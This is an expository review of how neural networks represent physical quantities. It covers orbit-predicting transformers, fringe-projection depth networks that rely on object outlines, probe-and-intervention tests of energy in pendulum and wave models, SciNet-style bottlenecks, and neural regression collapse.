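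Limiting how many past positions the network sees therefore changes which quantities it represents most precisely. With two positions and a fixed star mass, the acceleration is the only part of Newton's update that the network cannot get by adding and subtracting positions. A longer context lets it reduce the noise by fitting the whole orbit. At the best noise level in the earlier tests, 0.1 per coordinate, a velocity calculated from two successive positions has an error of about 0.7 in each direction, while a typical orbital speed is about 1. Networks with shorter contexts represented force more precisely but predicted future positions less accurately.

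Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian, but their probes show only which quantities can be decoded from each network. Each network also represented the other's quantities fairly well, and the researchers did not alter these values to see whether the predictions changed. A network may not use a quantity that can be decoded from it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) decoded energy from a network trained on similar orbits, but altering it had almost no effect on the next prediction. A context of two positions would also be too short for the data of Vafa and colleagues, because their stars had different masses and it takes at least three positions to work out how strongly a particular star pulls.

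### Whether Kepler's rule is a shortcut

The original network probably represented the force to some extent, since a similar one represented it approximately. Fine-tuning may have made the force harder to detect, at least in the solar system test. But the clearest explanation for the missing law is that the task did not require it. The training data contained only undisturbed orbits, which a network can extend without computing the force.

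A plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton* describes the original network as apparently relying on shortcuts. Liu views Kepler's rule more favourably in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, arguing that several models of the world can be equally valid when the only task is to predict orbits. Vafa similarly says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that Kepler's and Newton's models predicted orbits about equally well, but that Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks.

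Whether Kepler's rule counts as a shortcut depends on the intended solution. It is not a shortcut if the goal is to predict undisturbed orbits, because it works for a single planet around any star, including orbits of sizes and shapes absent from training. It is a shortcut if the goal is Newton's law, because it fails under some changes where Newton's law still holds. For example, if a passing body briefly pushes the planet, Newton's law can correctly predict the later motion from the first two positions after the push, but an ellipse fitted to the planet's whole past path will be wrong. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a test.

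The original network may not even follow Kepler's rule. The evidence that transformers represent the ellipse's constants comes from the networks of Liu and colleagues, which used continuous positions and simpler data. The original network might instead imitate similar training orbits, as Kang and colleagues suggested for video generators. Such imitation would be a shortcut even for undisturbed orbits, because it would fail for stars much heavier or lighter than those in training, whereas Kepler's rule would still work.

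## Depth from projected stripes: object outlines in place of the optical signal

An orbit predictor receives positions over time, but a depth sensor may have only a single picture of a still object. In fringe projection profilometry, a projector casts light and dark stripes onto an object, and a camera beside it records how the surface displaces them. A point's position in the stripe pattern, called its phase, gives its distance from the camera. Phase is a physical signal, but it does not describe motion. A network that neglected phase in favour of outlines would therefore show that shortcuts can displace kinds of physical quantities other than speed and force.

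### From stripes to distance

The brightness of the projected pattern varies as a cosine wave. At one camera pixel, the recorded brightness is

I = A + B cos Φ,

where A is the average brightness, B the contrast of the stripes and Φ the phase. Φ grows by 2π from each stripe to the next, so it identifies the line of the projector's pattern that lit the point. Light from that line spreads out in a plane, the pixel looks along a ray, and the point lies where the two meet.

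Because the cosine repeats, engineers split the phase into two parts,

Φ = φ + 2πk,

where φ is the position within a stripe and the whole number k is the stripe number. Conventional systems find φ by projecting the pattern several times, each time shifted by a known amount. They then find k with a series of black-and-white patterns that give each stripe its own code. This achieves errors below a millimetre, but the object has to stay still throughout. Single-shot methods try to recover depth from one image.

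Haroon, Lakshman and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry*, prove that one image does not determine depth unless something else fixes the stripe number. Adding 2πm to the phase Φ, for any whole number m, moves the matching line in the projector by m stripe widths but leaves the brightness unchanged, so the same brightness fits several distances.

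A wrong stripe number does more harm at long range. In a simplified geometry, the distance is Z = fb/d, where f is the focal length, b the separation of camera and projector, and d the offset between matching positions in their two images. A small change Δd changes the distance by about Z²Δd/(fb). A mistake of m stripes of width P changes d by mP, so the depth error is about

Z²mP/(fb).

Doubling the distance quadruples this error. Haroon, Fleming and Li (2026) report in *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* that a mistake of one stripe causes a depth error of 50 to 100 mm in their simulated system, where objects are 1.5 to 2.1 metres away.

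The proof treats each pixel separately, but a network receives the whole image. On a smooth, connected surface, the network could count stripes from one point to the next, leaving only the number of the first stripe unknown, but the count fails across a sudden jump in depth.

### A network trained on 40 objects

The data were simulated images of 50 objects, including bottles, boxes and power drills, each seen from six angles. Forty objects supplied the 240 training images and five others the 30 test images. The full collection has 15,600 images, with 52 projected patterns for every view, but the main experiments used only one pattern.

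The best of four networks was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it, with direct connections from early to late layers. Its mean error on the test objects was 14.54 mm. A variant with 3.7 times as many weights did worse, at 18.81 mm.

Haroon and colleagues describe 14.54 mm as 18 per cent of an 80 mm object depth range. However, *Comprehensive Machine Learning Benchmarking for Fringe Projection Profilometry with Photorealistic Synthetic Data* (Lakshman, Haroon and Li, 2026), the earlier paper that introduced the data, applies that percentage only to objects with an 80 mm range. Two of the objects it illustrates have ranges of about 216 and 465 mm.

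The researchers also rescaled the depths in each picture separately, using

scaled depth = (Z − Z_min) / (Z_max − Z_min).

The researchers rescaled each object's depths so that its nearest point was 0 and its farthest was 1, and they set the background to 0 as well. They used the true nearest and farthest distances to convert the network's outputs back to millimetres, so the figure of 14.54 mm measures errors in shape and not in overall distance. In an earlier comparison, a network that predicted millimetres directly had a mean error of 148 mm, compared with 16.20 mm with rescaling.

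### Three tests for reliance on outlines

To find out how the U-Net predicted depth, Haroon and colleagues first trained small readout networks on its frozen activations. Some reconstructed a map of outlines, the places where the true depth changes sharply, and others reconstructed the depth itself. The paper calls these networks linear probes, although each has four convolutional layers. Averaged over nine U-Net layers, the squared error was 0.000379 for outlines and 0.001069 for depth, which is 2.82 times as large. The ratio fell from 5.9 in the first layer to 1.1 in one of the late ones.

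They then used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to map the regions of a layer that most influence the output. On average, these maps had a correlation of 0.136 with the outlines and 0.107 with the local contrast of the stripes. Both correlations are weak, each accounting for less than 2 per cent of the variance, and the correlation with outlines was higher in only four of the six layers. The paper acknowledges that a difference of this size is not conclusive.

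The third test used a picture of a flat, striped plane at 1.8 metres. Haroon and colleagues expected that a network that decodes the stripes would predict a uniform depth. The U-Net's outputs averaged 0.088, close to the background value of 0, but ranged from −1.19 to 4.38. They conclude that the network detects an object's outline and fills it with a learned shape, and that it has nothing to fill in when the surface is featureless.

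The plane is a less decisive test than it seems. The paper does not specify which uniform value would have been correct. For a plane directly facing the camera, the nearest and farthest distances are equal, so the rescaling formula divides zero by zero. An output of 0 could mean either background or the nearest point of an object. Training also favoured an output of 0, because the objects stood in front of a flat, striped surface that was always labelled 0. A network could learn to recognise that surface from its evenly spaced stripes as well as from its lack of features.

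The outputs far outside 0 to 1 are still a failure, but the object's shape may not be the only cause. The follow-up paper describes the background around the plane as outside the training distribution, and the network could have filled in the plane's rectangular outline.

### No test measured phase in the depth network

The readouts tested for outlines and depth but not phase, so they cannot show whether the U-Net never computed phase, computed it without using it, or lost it during training. The U-Net's direct connections also carry early activations to the late layers, so information about the stripes could bypass the middle of the network. A readout for the sine and cosine of φ, compared with the same readout on an untrained U-Net, would at least show where phase can be decoded.

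The ratio of 2.82 is also hard to interpret. An outline map is nearly zero over most of the picture, so even a poor readout can have a small squared error. The outlines also come from the true depth, so a network that decoded the stripes perfectly would produce a depth map from which outlines are easy to extract.

In the follow-up, Haroon and colleagues applied the same tests to a U-Net that outputs the sine and cosine of φ. They supplied the true stripe number and calculated the depth with a fixed formula.

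| Measurement | Network that outputs depth | Network that outputs phase |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error on test objects | 14.54 mm | 4.46 mm |
| Readout error for depth, divided by that for outlines | 2.82 | 5.02 |
| Influence on depth: correlation with outlines, divided by that with stripes | 1.28 | 1.54 |
| Flat plane at 1.8 metres | Mostly close to the background value | 1.795 metres |

Both ratios are higher for the network that outputs phase, even though it has to decode the stripes to do its task, so high ratios do not identify a shortcut. The second ratio also depends on which output the researchers examine. It fell to 1.06 when they traced influence on the phase output instead of the depth.

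The lower error is better evidence that the original network left useful information in the stripes unused. The comparison is uneven because only the phase network received the stripe number. But the stripe number alone narrows the depth only to a band 50 to 100 mm wide, and always guessing the middle of that band would give a mean error of roughly 13 to 25 mm. The phase network had to extract phase from the image to reach 4.46 mm, and it learned to do so from the same 240 training views.

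The depth network may still have partly used the stripes. When Haroon and colleagues blacked out the background and retrained the network, its error on objects rose from 16.20 to 45.01 mm, even though the outlines should have been easier to see. They suggest that the background stripes give the network a reference for phase. Alternatively, the retraining may have gone badly, since the error on the background also rose, from 0.92 to 12.16 mm, and plain black areas should have been easy to recognise.

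### A shortcut or a sensible guess

Relying on shape is not necessarily a shortcut. If a picture does not contain enough information to determine depth, no rule can recover the missing information from the picture alone, and an estimate based on the object's shape may be the best available.

Suppose the stripes at one point are compatible with distances of 1.66, 1.74 and 1.82 metres. In the training data, objects with this outline usually have that point at about 1.75 metres, give or take 2 cm. Choosing 1.74 metres is a sensible guess, because it uses the outline to select the stripe number and the phase to get the exact distance. Answering 1.75 metres regardless of the phase is a shortcut, because it ignores information in the picture. A researcher can tell the two apart by changing the surface slightly while keeping the outline the same, since only the estimate that uses the phase will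 change.

*PG-MCPM* (Evans, Mishra and Van der Jeught, 2026) describes a system that deliberately combines the two sources of information. Its scanner projects four overlapping stripe patterns in a single image, in two directions and two widths. At a distance of 0.35 metres, the combination of all four phases repeats only every 66 mm of depth. One network makes a rough depth estimate and predicts the four phases, and a search then finds the depth near that estimate that best fits all four. On two objects absent from training, the rough estimate was within 1 mm of the correct depth at 6.8 per cent of the measured points, and the combined result at 86.7 per cent. The rough estimate had a mean error of 9.3 mm, which is far too large for precise measurement but small enough to select the stripe numbers.

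Missing information probably explains less of the U-Net's error than the non-uniqueness proof suggests. On a smooth, connected object, a wrong number for the first stripe moves every point by nearly the same distance. For an object 80 mm deep at 1.8 metres, the shift differs by only about 9 per cent between the nearest and farthest points. Rescaling the depth to a range of 0 to 1 removes a common shift, so phase could determine nearly all of the scaled depth without the true stripe number. The U-Net's mean error on one view of a bottle was 21.65 mm, while the phase network's error on a view of a bottle with the same name was 1.63 mm. The U-Net therefore probably fails to use available information on smooth objects, although some reliance on shape is unavoidable for objects with sudden jumps in depth.

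### Whether more data would help

Haroon and colleagues claim that more data or larger networks would not remove the shortcut, because neither changes the hypothesis space, the set of rules training can choose from. But data can change which rule fits best, as the few exceptional carts did in the cart model.

Forty objects are also few enough for a network to recognise each view by its outline and recall the matching depths. It could then fit the training images without using phase, even though phase would help with new objects. Evans and colleagues found signs of this in a network they trained to predict only depth from real scans. Its mean error was about 1 mm on three of the training objects and 12.08 mm on unseen ones, and they mention memorisation as a possible reason.

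When Haroon and colleagues trained on 18 shifted versions of the stripes for every view, the error fell from 16.20 mm to 12.87 mm with horizontal stripes and to 12.36 mm with vertical ones. This does not test their claim, because the additional images showed the same 40 objects. The correct depth also stayed the same while the stripes moved, so training favored a rule that ignores the stripes' exact position. The improvement could therefore come from a better rule based on shape.

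The best support for the claim comes from another experiment by Evans and colleagues, who used 15,000 simulated images. Their depth-only networks were no more accurate where the stripes fell than elsewhere, so many images alone did not make the networks use the stripes. However, the stripes were only 4 to 7 projector pixels wide and, judging by the wider stripes in the same scanner, would repeat about every 4 to 7 mm of depth at 0.35 metres. The best networks had mean errors of 5 to 6 mm, too large to tell neighbouring stripes apart, so phase may have given them little usable information.

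To settle the question, an experiment would have to vary the number of different surfaces while keeping the number of images constant. The surfaces would share one outline but have random relief, so that a network could not infer the depth within the outline from its shape. The researchers would supply the stripe number, or use overlapping patterns that make it recoverable, and train the same U-Net to predict actual distances. If its error on new surfaces stayed high however many it was trained on, while a network that outputs phase succeeded on the same data, Haroon and colleagues would be right. If the error fell close to that of the phase network, and the predictions followed small changes in relief, the narrow training data would be the cause.

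Part of the material already exists. Evans, Devlieghere and colleagues (2024) 3D-printed a target with randomly varying surfaces and collected more than 10,000 real pairs of stripe images and height maps for *Deep Learning for Single-Shot Structured Light Profilometry*.

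## Pendulums and waves: energy that is present but unused, or never computed

Liao and Cao measured energy inside neural networks, mainly small ones that predict the motion of simple physical systems, and altered it to see whether the predictions changed. In some of these networks, energy could be decoded almost perfectly, but altering it seemed to have no effect on the prediction. In another, energy could barely be decoded. Haroon and colleagues did not measure phase inside their depth network or test whether altering it changed the predicted depth.

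### Giving one pendulum another's energy

The simplest network receives a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω (how fast the angle changes) and predicts both one short time step later. For a pendulum of unit mass and length, the energy is

H = ½ω² − g cos θ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Without friction, H stays constant throughout the swing. The test has five steps, all on a trained network with frozen weights:

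1. Fit a linear readout that predicts energy from the activations h of a hidden layer. Its weights, scaled to length one, give the energy direction u.
2. Run the network on a target state s and on a donor state s′, and record both sets of activations.
3. Replace the target's component along u with the donor's, and leave everything else alone: h_new = h(s) + u·(uᵀh(s′) − uᵀh(s)).
4. Let the network finish its prediction from h_new, and record how much a chosen output changes.
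5. Repeat this for many pairs of states, and correlate the change in the output with the difference in true energy, H(s′) − H(s).

A correlation near +1 means the output follows the donor's energy. Liao and Cao limit the test to one step because errors would build up over a longer prediction and obscure the direct effect. As controls, they repeat it with a random direction and with a readout fitted to shuffled energies, both of which should give a correlation of about zero. They penalize the readout's weights, which avoids the main fault that Emneby and colleagues found in ordinary probes.

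Energy could be decoded from the pendulum network at R² = 1.00, but the correlation for next-state prediction was −0.01. Liao and Cao then trained a small new readout on the same frozen activations to predict the turning point, the largest angle the pendulum reaches. The correlation for this readout was +0.97.

### Why the current state makes energy redundant

Over a short time step Δt, the pendulum moves according to

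next θ ≈ θ + ωΔt

next ω ≈ ω − g sin θ · Δt.

Neither formula contains the energy H. Since θ and ω already determine H, knowing it cannot improve the prediction, so energy is an unneeded quantity in the sense defined at the start. But a network that ignores energy has not necessarily learned a shortcut, because the two formulas are the correct law of motion and hold at any energy.

At the turning point, by contrast, the pendulum is momentarily at rest, so H = −g cos θ_max and energy alone determines the angle. With g = 9.81, a pendulum that passes its lowest point at 1 radian per second swings out to about 18 degrees, and one that passes at 2 radians per second reaches about 37 degrees. A network can't predict this angle without computing energy or something equivalent to it.

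Energy can be decodable even if the network does not use it. Each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of θ and ω, and a weighted sum of enough such units can approximate ½ω² − g cos θ. Training may contribute little to this. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, examined six randomly weighted copies of DreamerV3, a network that predicts video through a compressed internal state. Bao found polynomial functions of that state whose correlation with a pendulum's energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. Liao and Cao do not report a comparison with untrained networks.

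### The wave network hardly computed energy

Liao and Cao also trained networks on a simulated wave that moves along a line of 32 points. Energy was decodable at only R² = 0.13 from the network that predicted the wave's next state, compared with 0.99 from a network trained on energy itself.

One possible reason is that the wave equation is linear, so each number in the next state is a weighted sum of numbers in the current one. A network can therefore predict the wave perfectly without squaring anything, while the energy is a sum of squares, with contributions from the wave's speed and slope at every point. The pendulum's motion is nonlinear and involves only two numbers, so a combination of hidden units that tracks the energy is much more likely to arise by accident.

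"Never computed" here means only that a linear probe can't recover the quantity, which may still be present in another form. When Liao and Cao forced a pendulum network to pass everything through two numbers, those numbers stored the pendulum's state, but a linear readout recovered energy with an R² of only about 0.003. The energy can still be calculated exactly from that state, using the square of the angular velocity and the cosine of the angle.

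| System | Quantity | Decodable (R²) | Correlation for the next state | Correlation for a target that depends on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Pendulum, transformer given past states | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.70 |
| Oscillating electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle attracted to a fixed centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
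| Wave | Energy | 0.13 (next-state network), 0.99 (energy network) | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Poseidon-B, a fluid model | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

For the wave, the next-state network's correlation of zero means little, because the readout that defined the energy direction captured hardly any of the energy. Liao and Cao's summary of results gives only the figure of 0.99 for the wave beside that correlation, which makes the wave look like another case of energy that is present but unused.

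Poseidon-B is a much larger network, with 158 million weights, which other researchers had trained to predict fluids and similar systems. Liao and Cao tested it on 512 simulated flows. Kinetic energy was decodable in its narrowest layer, but replacing it there had almost no measured effect on the predicted flow. Replacing the sum of one velocity component over the whole flow also had no clear effect in that layer. In a layer close to the output, the correlation was +0.36 for the sum and −0.04 for kinetic energy. The sum is a total of numbers that the model outputs, so near the output it is hard to alter the sum without altering those numbers, or the reverse.

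### What the correlation can miss

The +0.97 figure describes the new readout, not the original pendulum network. A linear readout trained to output energy is itself a probe, so its output has to change when its own direction changes. The test shows that a later component could use the energy information. Liao and Cao draw the stronger conclusion that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. To test this, they would have to train whole networks on different objectives and then alter energy inside each one. Their comparison of the two wave networks comes closest, but it concerns what each network computes, not what it uses.

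The correlation of −0.01 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the pendulum's outputs can be positive or negative. Suppose a network uses energy to set the pendulum's speed, and two pendulums pass the lowest point at 2 radians per second, one moving right and the other left. If both were given the energy of a pendulum moving at 3 radians per second, the predicted angular velocity would rise from 2 to 3 for the first and fall from −2 to −3 for the second. If the data contain equally many swings in both directions, these changes cancel, and the correlation is zero even though the network uses energy. Replacing the entire state with the donor's would also give a correlation of about zero, although it would change the prediction completely.

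The same problem affects the other quantities with near-zero results. Energy and angular momentum stay the same when all the outputs change sign, so their correlation with a single output tends to cancel. Comparing the slopes with those for random directions, as Liao and Cao do, doesn't help because slopes cancel in the same way. A better test would calculate the energy of the predicted next state and check whether it follows the donor's.

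Extra copies of a quantity can also hide its use. If a layer represents energy in several places, replacing one copy leaves the others carrying the original value. Liao and Cao measured this in pendulum networks of different widths, whose output was trained on an energy-related target and so had to depend on energy. The correlation was +0.70 with 16 hidden units but only +0.19 with 64, although energy was equally decodable in both. They therefore describe their positive results as lower bounds, but extra copies also make their zeros less conclusive. In the next-state network, they replaced up to 16 directions at once and still found slopes no larger than for random directions, which reasonably addresses the problem of extra copies but not the problem of cancelling signs.

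The paper's figures for momentum in a system of two bodies joined by a spring are unusable as printed. It gives −1.02 in one place and −0.69 in another, but a correlation can't be lower than −1, so the first figure is either a mistake or a different measurement.

The pendulum network probably does ignore energy, because the equations give it no reason to do otherwise. The intervention has not demonstrated this.

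In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) change the physical quantity in the input, so they don't need to find a direction. They studied a transformer that converts motion-capture recordings of a walking person into the signal a radar would receive. By the Doppler law, the radar frequency is f = 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. They scaled v up or down or reversed it, left the sideways motion unchanged, and checked whether the predicted frequency changed in proportion. They then copied activations from the altered run into the original one, a few components at a time. Half of the network's components accounted for 91 per cent of its agreement with the law. This task requires speed because the target depends directly on it.

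### Twelve models with the same decodable quantity

Whether a network uses a quantity matters most when conditions change. In a separate experiment, Liao and Cao compared twelve models on a task with a misleading cue. The quantity that determined the correct answer was decodable from all twelve at R² = 1.00. On data where the cue no longer worked, six models had an accuracy of 1.00 and the other six had an accuracy of 0.14, a difference that probes alone would not have revealed.

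Liao and Cao argue that their intervention could have predicted the failures. For each model, they subtracted the correlation for the model's own output from the correlation for a readout trained on the relevant quantity. This difference was about +0.66 in the models that succeeded and −0.13 in those that failed, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.97. But two tight groups of six will produce a correlation close to 1 for any measure that separates them, so this result does not show that the difference can rank models that fall between the groups.

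Liao and Cao also interpret this difference in two opposite ways. For the pendulum, it is 0.97 − (−0.01) = 0.98, and they take this high value as a sign that the network does not use energy. Among the twelve models, they take a high value as a sign that the model does use the relevant quantity. The evidence that decodability can give false assurance rests only on the R² values and the accuracies, so it does not depend on this difference.

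*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch outside physics. The paper splits a model's activations into many features and ranks them twice, once by their weight in a probe and once by their influence on the model's output. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the output much more than removing the same number that ranked high only by probe weight.

### When small errors in energy add up

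Energy adds no information when predicting a single step from an exactly known state. But in a long prediction, the network starts each later step from its own slightly wrong result, and the next-state objective does not directly require these errors to leave the energy unchanged.

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, trained a diffusion model to predict how a pendulum's state changes from one step to the next. Over 200 steps, its mean squared error was only 0.00034, but the energy along each predicted path varied 36,000 times as much as along the true one. This ratio overstates the failure, because the true energy is constant apart from rounding and simulation errors, so almost any variation is thousands of times larger. The predicted energy had a standard deviation of 0.023, less than 0.2 per cent of the range of energies in the data. Still, the 200 steps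 covered only one second of motion, and the energy drifted even though the researchers nudged each step back towards a learned estimate of the starting energy.

Bao tested whether such drift makes predictions worse. He trained three DreamerV3 models on pendulum videos without explicitly providing any information about energy. He then searched each model's internal state for a quantity that stayed constant within a video but differed between videos. In all three models, the quantity he found had a correlation of about 0.97 with energy. When he ran the same search on models trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy, he found no comparable quantity.

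This quantity stayed almost constant while the models received real frames, but drifted once they predicted from their own output. When Bao pushed the internal state back towards the quantity's starting value at every step, the error over 50 steps fell by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent. Random constraints of the same kind usually raised the error, with a median increase of 54 per cent. The improvement is small, though, and in one of the three models several random constraints worked better than this one. The experiment suggests that the models would have predicted slightly better if they had kept energy constant, but it doesn't show that they used energy.

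A network rewarded only for finding a conserved quantity may not find energy. Bukowski and colleagues trained a network to output a number that changes little along each path but differs between paths. For the pendulum, this number had almost no linear relation to energy (R² = 0.0006). When they also rewarded agreement with the true energy at the start of each path, R² rose to 0.997.

### SciNet: a bottleneck that keeps what the questions require

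A wide hidden layer has room for quantities the task doesn't need. A bottleneck, a layer with only a few units, forces the network to leave most of them out. The last layers of ordinary regression networks can also end up representing only a few quantities, even though they aren't designed to. A bottleneck also makes it easier to show that the network uses a quantity, because everything that reaches the output has to pass through it.

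SciNet, the network that Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, is an early example. An encoder compresses observations of a physical system into a few numbers. A second network, the decoder, has to answer a question using only these numbers. Training rewards correct answers and, in some of the experiments, discourages the encoder from storing more than it needs.

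In one experiment, SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum over five seconds and had to predict its position at some time up to ten seconds. The stiffness, which sets how strongly the pendulum is pulled back, and the strength of the damping varied from case to case. Of the three numbers available to it, SciNet used one to store the damping and another to store the stiffness, and kept the third almost constant. Its errors were below 2 per cent of the starting amplitude.

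SciNet did not store the amplitude, the mass or the starting phase, because they were the same in every example. The network could build their values into its weights, so it would fail if a pendulum started from a different height. Iten and colleagues also note that their results depend on training data in which the physical parameters vary independently. If stiff pendulums had always been strongly damped, a single number could have described both stiffness and damping, much as ball size was enough to predict the dent in the clay.

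A bottleneck can also make a network use a conserved quantity. In another experiment, a free particle hits a particle fixed to a rotating rod. SciNet receives the paths of both particles before the collision. The question contains the free particle's path afterwards, and the network has to predict where the rotating one will be. With both masses and the rod's length equal to one, conservation of angular momentum gives

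rotation speed after = J + v′,

where J is the total angular momentum before the collision and v′ is the free particle's velocity afterwards, along the direction that matters. The question supplies v′, so J is all the decoder needs to know about how fast things moved before the collision. Iten and colleagues gave SciNet a single number for its bottleneck, and it stored J, with errors below 4 per cent of the rod's length. No separate intervention is necessary to show that the decoder depends on this number, since it has no other source of information about the earlier motion.

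### Finding angle and angular velocity by predicting the future

SciNet's designers had to choose the questions. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, replace them with one general task, which is to keep whatever in the past helps to predict the future. The past X and the future Y are short stretches of video, and the same encoder compresses them into Z_X and Z_Y. Training minimises

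I(X; Z_X) + I(Y; Z_Y) − β·I(Z_X; Z_Y),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first two terms penalise storing details of the video. The last rewards a summary of the past that reveals the summary of the future, and with β = 100 it dominates. The network never has to reproduce the pixels.

The videos show a simulated pendulum without friction and come from Chen, Huang and colleagues' *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021). Their network predicted the next frames in full, but its predictions broke down when they shrank its bottleneck directly to the two numbers that describe a pendulum.

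Martini and colleagues found that the information about the future stopped rising once the bottleneck had two numbers and the encoder received two frames. Plotted on a plane, the two numbers formed a ring on which the direction from the centre corresponded to the angle and the distance from the centre to the angular velocity. Four to eight videos were enough to recover the angle accurately, but the angular velocity required about 256. The researchers reported the best of ten training runs for each setting, so a typical run would do less well.

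The network was trained without velocity labels, but it retained velocity because future motion depends on it. It did not need a separate number for energy, which can be calculated from position and velocity. Martini and colleagues do not claim that it learned the conserved quantities precisely, and its predictions became inaccurate over long periods.

#### A fixed pattern displaces the motion

Prediction favours dynamic variables only if no static feature makes prediction easier. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, added random noise to the same pendulum videos. When the noise changed in every frame, the method still recovered the angle about as well as a network trained on the correct angles. When each video had its own fixed noise pattern, the encoder grouped its outputs by video. With strong fixed noise, a readout of the angle did little better than guessing.

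This happens because the method estimates mutual information by having the network pick the true future from a set of alternatives, which in this experiment came from other videos. A fixed pattern is enough to identify the right video, so the network can succeed without representing the motion. In a related test with a moving dot, longer videos did not help, because the pattern identified them just as well as short ones.

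Gulati and Nemenman changed only the alternatives, taking them from other moments of the same video. The pattern is then the same in every alternative, so it no longer helps the network choose. With this change, the network recovered the angle about as well as the corresponding network trained on correct angles, even when the noise was fixed. The method still had trouble when the noise changed over a time about as long as a video, though longer videos reduced the error. It also requires each video to show a wide range of the system's motion.

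The new comparison removes the reward for storing anything that stays constant within a video, including physical quantities such as a frictionless pendulum's energy, mass and length. Energy remains available as long as the network stores both angle and angular velocity, but the network could fail to store the stiffness and damping that SciNet had to learn. If these differed between videos, the original comparison would reward the network for storing them, while the new one would do so only as far as they help distinguish moments within the same video.

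## Regression networks whose last layers keep only what the target needs

SciNet's designers built a bottleneck into it, but ordinary regression networks, which predict one or more numbers, can develop a similar one during training, even if every layer has hundreds of units. In neural regression collapse, the last layers keep only about as many directions of variation as the target has. This is the most direct evidence so far that training can erase physical quantities. In several of the experiments, the networks received a robot's positions and velocities as inputs, so these quantities were available at the start.

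Papyan, Han and Donoho described a related effect in classifiers in 2020, in which the activations for all examples of a class converge on a single point late in training. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found a counterpart in regression. They trained networks on six data sets that covered simulated robots, simulated driving and the ages of people in photographs. Each target consisted of one, two or three numbers, and the features (the activations that enter the last layer) ended up close to a subspace with that many dimensions. This collapse did not occur without weight decay.

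### Why a penalty leaves only the target

Suppose the target consists of n numbers and the last layer receives d features, where d is much larger than n. For M training examples, let Y be the n × M matrix of targets with their averages subtracted, H the d × M matrix of features, and W the n × d matrix of last-layer weights. The predictions are WH.

Andriopoulos and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model in which training can set every entry of H directly. For fixed W and a penalty of strength L on the features, training minimises

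½‖WH − Y‖² + ½L‖H‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to H is zero:

Wᵀ(WH − Y) + LH = 0, so H = (WᵀW + L·I)⁻¹WᵀY.

Rearranging the same condition gives H = Wᵀ(Y − WH)/L. Each example's features are therefore a weighted sum of the n rows of W, so the features of all the examples span at most n dimensions. A component outside the span of those rows would add to the penalty without changing any prediction, so it is zero at the minimum. Weight decay removed most of the cart's response to speed for the same reason.

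With no penalty, the perfect fits are

H = W⁺Y + (I − W⁺W)Z,

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W and Z is arbitrary. The last layer does not respond to the second term, so the features can fill all d dimensions. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) prove that as the penalties on W and H shrink towards zero in a fixed proportion, the best solution approaches the one with Z = 0. In this model, even a tiny penalty therefore selects collapsed features.

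A strong penalty also removes information needed to predict the target. Let c be the product of the penalties on W and H. If the target's components are uncorrelated, the best solution shrinks each predicted component by a fraction √c/σ, where σ is that component's standard deviation. Once √c reaches σ, the network predicts only the component's average. For components with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, √c = 0.01 shrinks the predictions by 1 and 10 per cent respectively. At √c = 0.1, the first prediction shrinks by 10 per cent, and the network predicts only the average for the second component.

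Real networks compute features from the inputs with shared weights, so they can't set each example's features separately. Weight decay also penalises those weights, not the features themselves. The model identifies the features that fit the targets with the smallest penalty, but it doesn't show whether a given network can produce them, how long training would take to reach them, or how many layers would collapse.

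### One torque from a position and a velocity

Suppose a network controls a robot joint by predicting a single number, the torque y = −2x − v. Here x is the joint's angle from its rest position and v its angular velocity, in units that give each a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. With one target, W is a single row w, and the formula for the features of one example becomes

h = wᵀy / (‖w‖² + L).

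In a fully collapsed layer, every feature is a fixed multiple of the torque. A joint at rest at x = 1 needs a torque of −2, and so does a joint passing x = 0 with v = 2. These two states therefore have identical features, and no later layer can distinguish them.

The layer therefore can't keep position and velocity as separate quantities. A linear probe of this layer would recover position with an R² of 0.8 and velocity with an R² of 0.2, because those are their shares of the variance in torque. The two R² values add up to 1 whenever position and velocity are independent and torque is a weighted sum of them, so if the controller responded more strongly to velocity, the layer would retain more information about velocity and less about position.

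Yet this network has learned the right rule, because it computes the correct torque from both quantities and only then discards their separate values. Collapse is therefore not itself a shortcut. A network that correctly predicts the dents in clay from kinetic energy could also collapse. After the laboratory swaps the heights, its collapsed layer would represent the two balls identically, because they land with the same energy.

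The lost information matters when someone reuses the collapsed features for another purpose, and how much it matters depends on how far the new target differs from the old one. A new last layer fitted to predict velocity could explain only 20 per cent of the variance. If the robot instead needed stronger damping, with a torque of −2x − 2v, a new last layer could still explain 90 per cent, because the new torque is close to a multiple of the old one.

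### Four signs of a collapsed layer

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, looked for collapse in layers below the last. They call a layer collapsed if its activations and weights contain information only about the target, and they test for this with four conditions. In the table, H has one row per example, N is the number of examples, and Σ is the covariance of the layer's activations. The columns of U are the n directions in which the activations vary most.

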